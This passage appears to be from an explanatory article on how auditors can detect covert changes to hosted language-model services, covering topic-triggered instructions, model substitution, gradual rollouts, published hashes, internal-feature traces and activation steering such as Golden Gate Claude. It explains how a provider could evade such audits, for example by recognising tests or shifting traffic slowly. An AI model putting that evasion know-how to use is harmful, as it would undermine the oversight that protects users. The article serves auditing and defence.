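Suppose a provider adds an instruction only when a request mentions a certain politician, and one request in 100,000 does. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have only a 3% chance of including one. If the test also flagged only 1% of the affected replies, an auditor would need about 30 million requests by the same formula. But an auditor who suspected the topic could ask about the politician 50 times and compare the answers with a reference in an afternoon. Users found Grok's February instruction because some of them happened to ask about the topic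 it covered.

Tests on other subjects cannot detect a rule that inspects each request and adds an instruction or calls another model only when a particular topic comes up, because the rule leaves all other requests unchanged. An instruction that is always present, such as a line in the system prompt, is easier to detect because it may slightly shift the log-probabilities for "x" even if it concerns only one politician. Retraining also often affects unrelated subjects. Gao and colleagues, for example, used Wikipedia prompts to detect a model trained on programming.

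OpenAI's cybersecurity fallback worked similarly, but it depended on the account rather than the topic. An auditor whose account OpenAI's classifier hadn't flagged would have received GPT-5.3-Codex on every request and missed that some customers were getting GPT-5.2.

These checks can also miss changes to a product the auditor doesn't test. xAI's API returned log-probabilities in 2025, but the altered instructions of May and July were for the bot that replies on X. Hourly checks of the API would probably have shown nothing while the bot was praising Hitler.

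A provider that recognises a test could give the auditor the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reduces this risk by using ordinary prompts. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, requires the provider to record which features inside the model were most active at each token and publish a hash of the whole record with the reply. The verifier chooses which parts to inspect only after the hash is published, so the provider can't prepare a different record to suit the inspection.

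The check rejected all 17 kinds of substitute that Liu tried on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time. Liu set the rejection limit for the smallest model at the highest score from 112 honest runs, so those runs couldn't produce a false alarm. The actual false-alarm rate could be up to 2.6%, too high for a service with millions of customers.

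Liu, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the hash doesn't prove that the record came from the calculation that produced the reply. Part of the defence is that faking the record would take almost as much computing as serving the model honestly. That should deter a provider that wants to save money, but it would do little to deter one that wants to influence what its users read.

### Closed models with no trusted reference

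When a closed model has no reference to test against, testers usually compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints this way and found no changes. This is reasonable evidence that those endpoints didn't change drastically during the monitoring, but not that they served the advertised model at the start.

The live monitor could also miss gradual changes, because it compared each day's log-probabilities with those of the day before. If a provider moved 3% of its traffic to a new model each day, a total shift of 2.0 would appear as a daily shift of only 0.06, far below the alarm threshold of 1.0. Engineers commonly introduce new software gradually, so this could happen without any intent to hide the change. An auditor can guard against missing it by also comparing each day with a fixed sample from the launch.

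Comparing a reseller's model with other models can help identify a substitute. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of one-token answers, needs no log-probabilities, and calibrates its results across many models instead of one reference copy. But a profile of a closed model has to come from the developer's own service, directly or indirectly. If the developer changed the model before the researchers collected the profile, a reseller serving the changed model would match the profile.

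*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes an auditor who holds secret verification material and examines only the reasoning summaries that users can see. This suits services that hide the full reasoning, but customers would have to trust the auditor.

A published hash could give customers a reference to check against without revealing the weights. If an independent evaluator tested a model on an attested machine and recorded the hash of its weights, customers could later check that the provider was serving them the same weights. Without that evaluation, a matching hash shows only that the provider hasn't changed the weights since publishing it.

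### A model steered towards a concept

A provider can also change a model's answers through activation steering, which leaves its weights and prompt unchanged. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and certain patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts. Steering adds or strengthens one of these patterns while the model is running, which makes text related to that concept more likely.

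The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or included a picture of it. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output identified it as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public use a version steered this way for about a day, and its answers to almost any question mentioned the bridge. This was not a divergence, because Anthropic announced the demonstration and labelled the model.

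Golden Gate Claude was easy to recognise because the effect was so strong. If steering raises the score of the bridge's name by d relative to all other candidates, it multiplies the odds of that name by e^d at a temperature of 1. These invented figures show the result in two situations:

| Situation | No steering | Weak steering (d = 1) | Strong steering (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word in a recipe | 0.01% | 0.027% | 23% |
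| Answer to "Name a famous bridge" | 30% | 54% | 99.9% |

With strong steering, the bridge appears in the recipe within a few words. With weak steering, it would come up about once in 3,700 words, and an auditor would need to compare some 100,000 words from each service to detect the difference. An auditor who asked the question about bridges would need only about 65 replies from each service to detect the same weak steering. In a real model, d varies from one context to the next, but detecting weak steering would similarly be much harder for an auditor who hasn't guessed the concept.

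How the other checks would probably respond can be worked out from what each one measures, though these are inferences and not test results:

| Check | Strong steering | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest known model from short answers | Unusual answers, perhaps a poor match | Probably still matches the advertised model |
| Log-probabilities against a reference or the service's past | Clear difference | Difference only if it exceeds the tolerance |
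| Hash of the stored weights | No difference | No difference |
| Attestation of all serving software and settings | Different hash, if the expected version has no steering | Same as for strong steering |
| Liu's record of internal features | Possible difference, if the steering acts at or before the recorded layer | Less likely to exceed the limit |

Log-probabilities are the most promising of these for an outsider who doesn't know which concept is being steered, because steering that acts on every request can also slightly change the scores of ordinary words. The bridge's name would rarely help in the recipe, since with a probability of 0.027% it would probably not be among the 20 candidates an API returns. An auditor who found a small shift still couldn't tell steering from retraining, a new system prompt or different chips.

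Fine-tuning can train a model to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when someone was steering them and towards what. The best model detected 95.5% of steering towards concepts that weren't in its training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. But the training also made the models easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points on a set of factual questions. Only someone with the weights can do this training, so customers can't use it to test an ordinary service. They will learn very little by asking an untrained model whether anyone is steering it.

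None of the confirmed divergences described so far involved covert steering. Mark Riedl named it as a possible explanation for Grok's replies about South Africa, but xAI attributed them to a changed prompt. Steering also can't be ruled out for the softer answers Grok gave about misinformation in April 2025, though there is no specific evidence for it.
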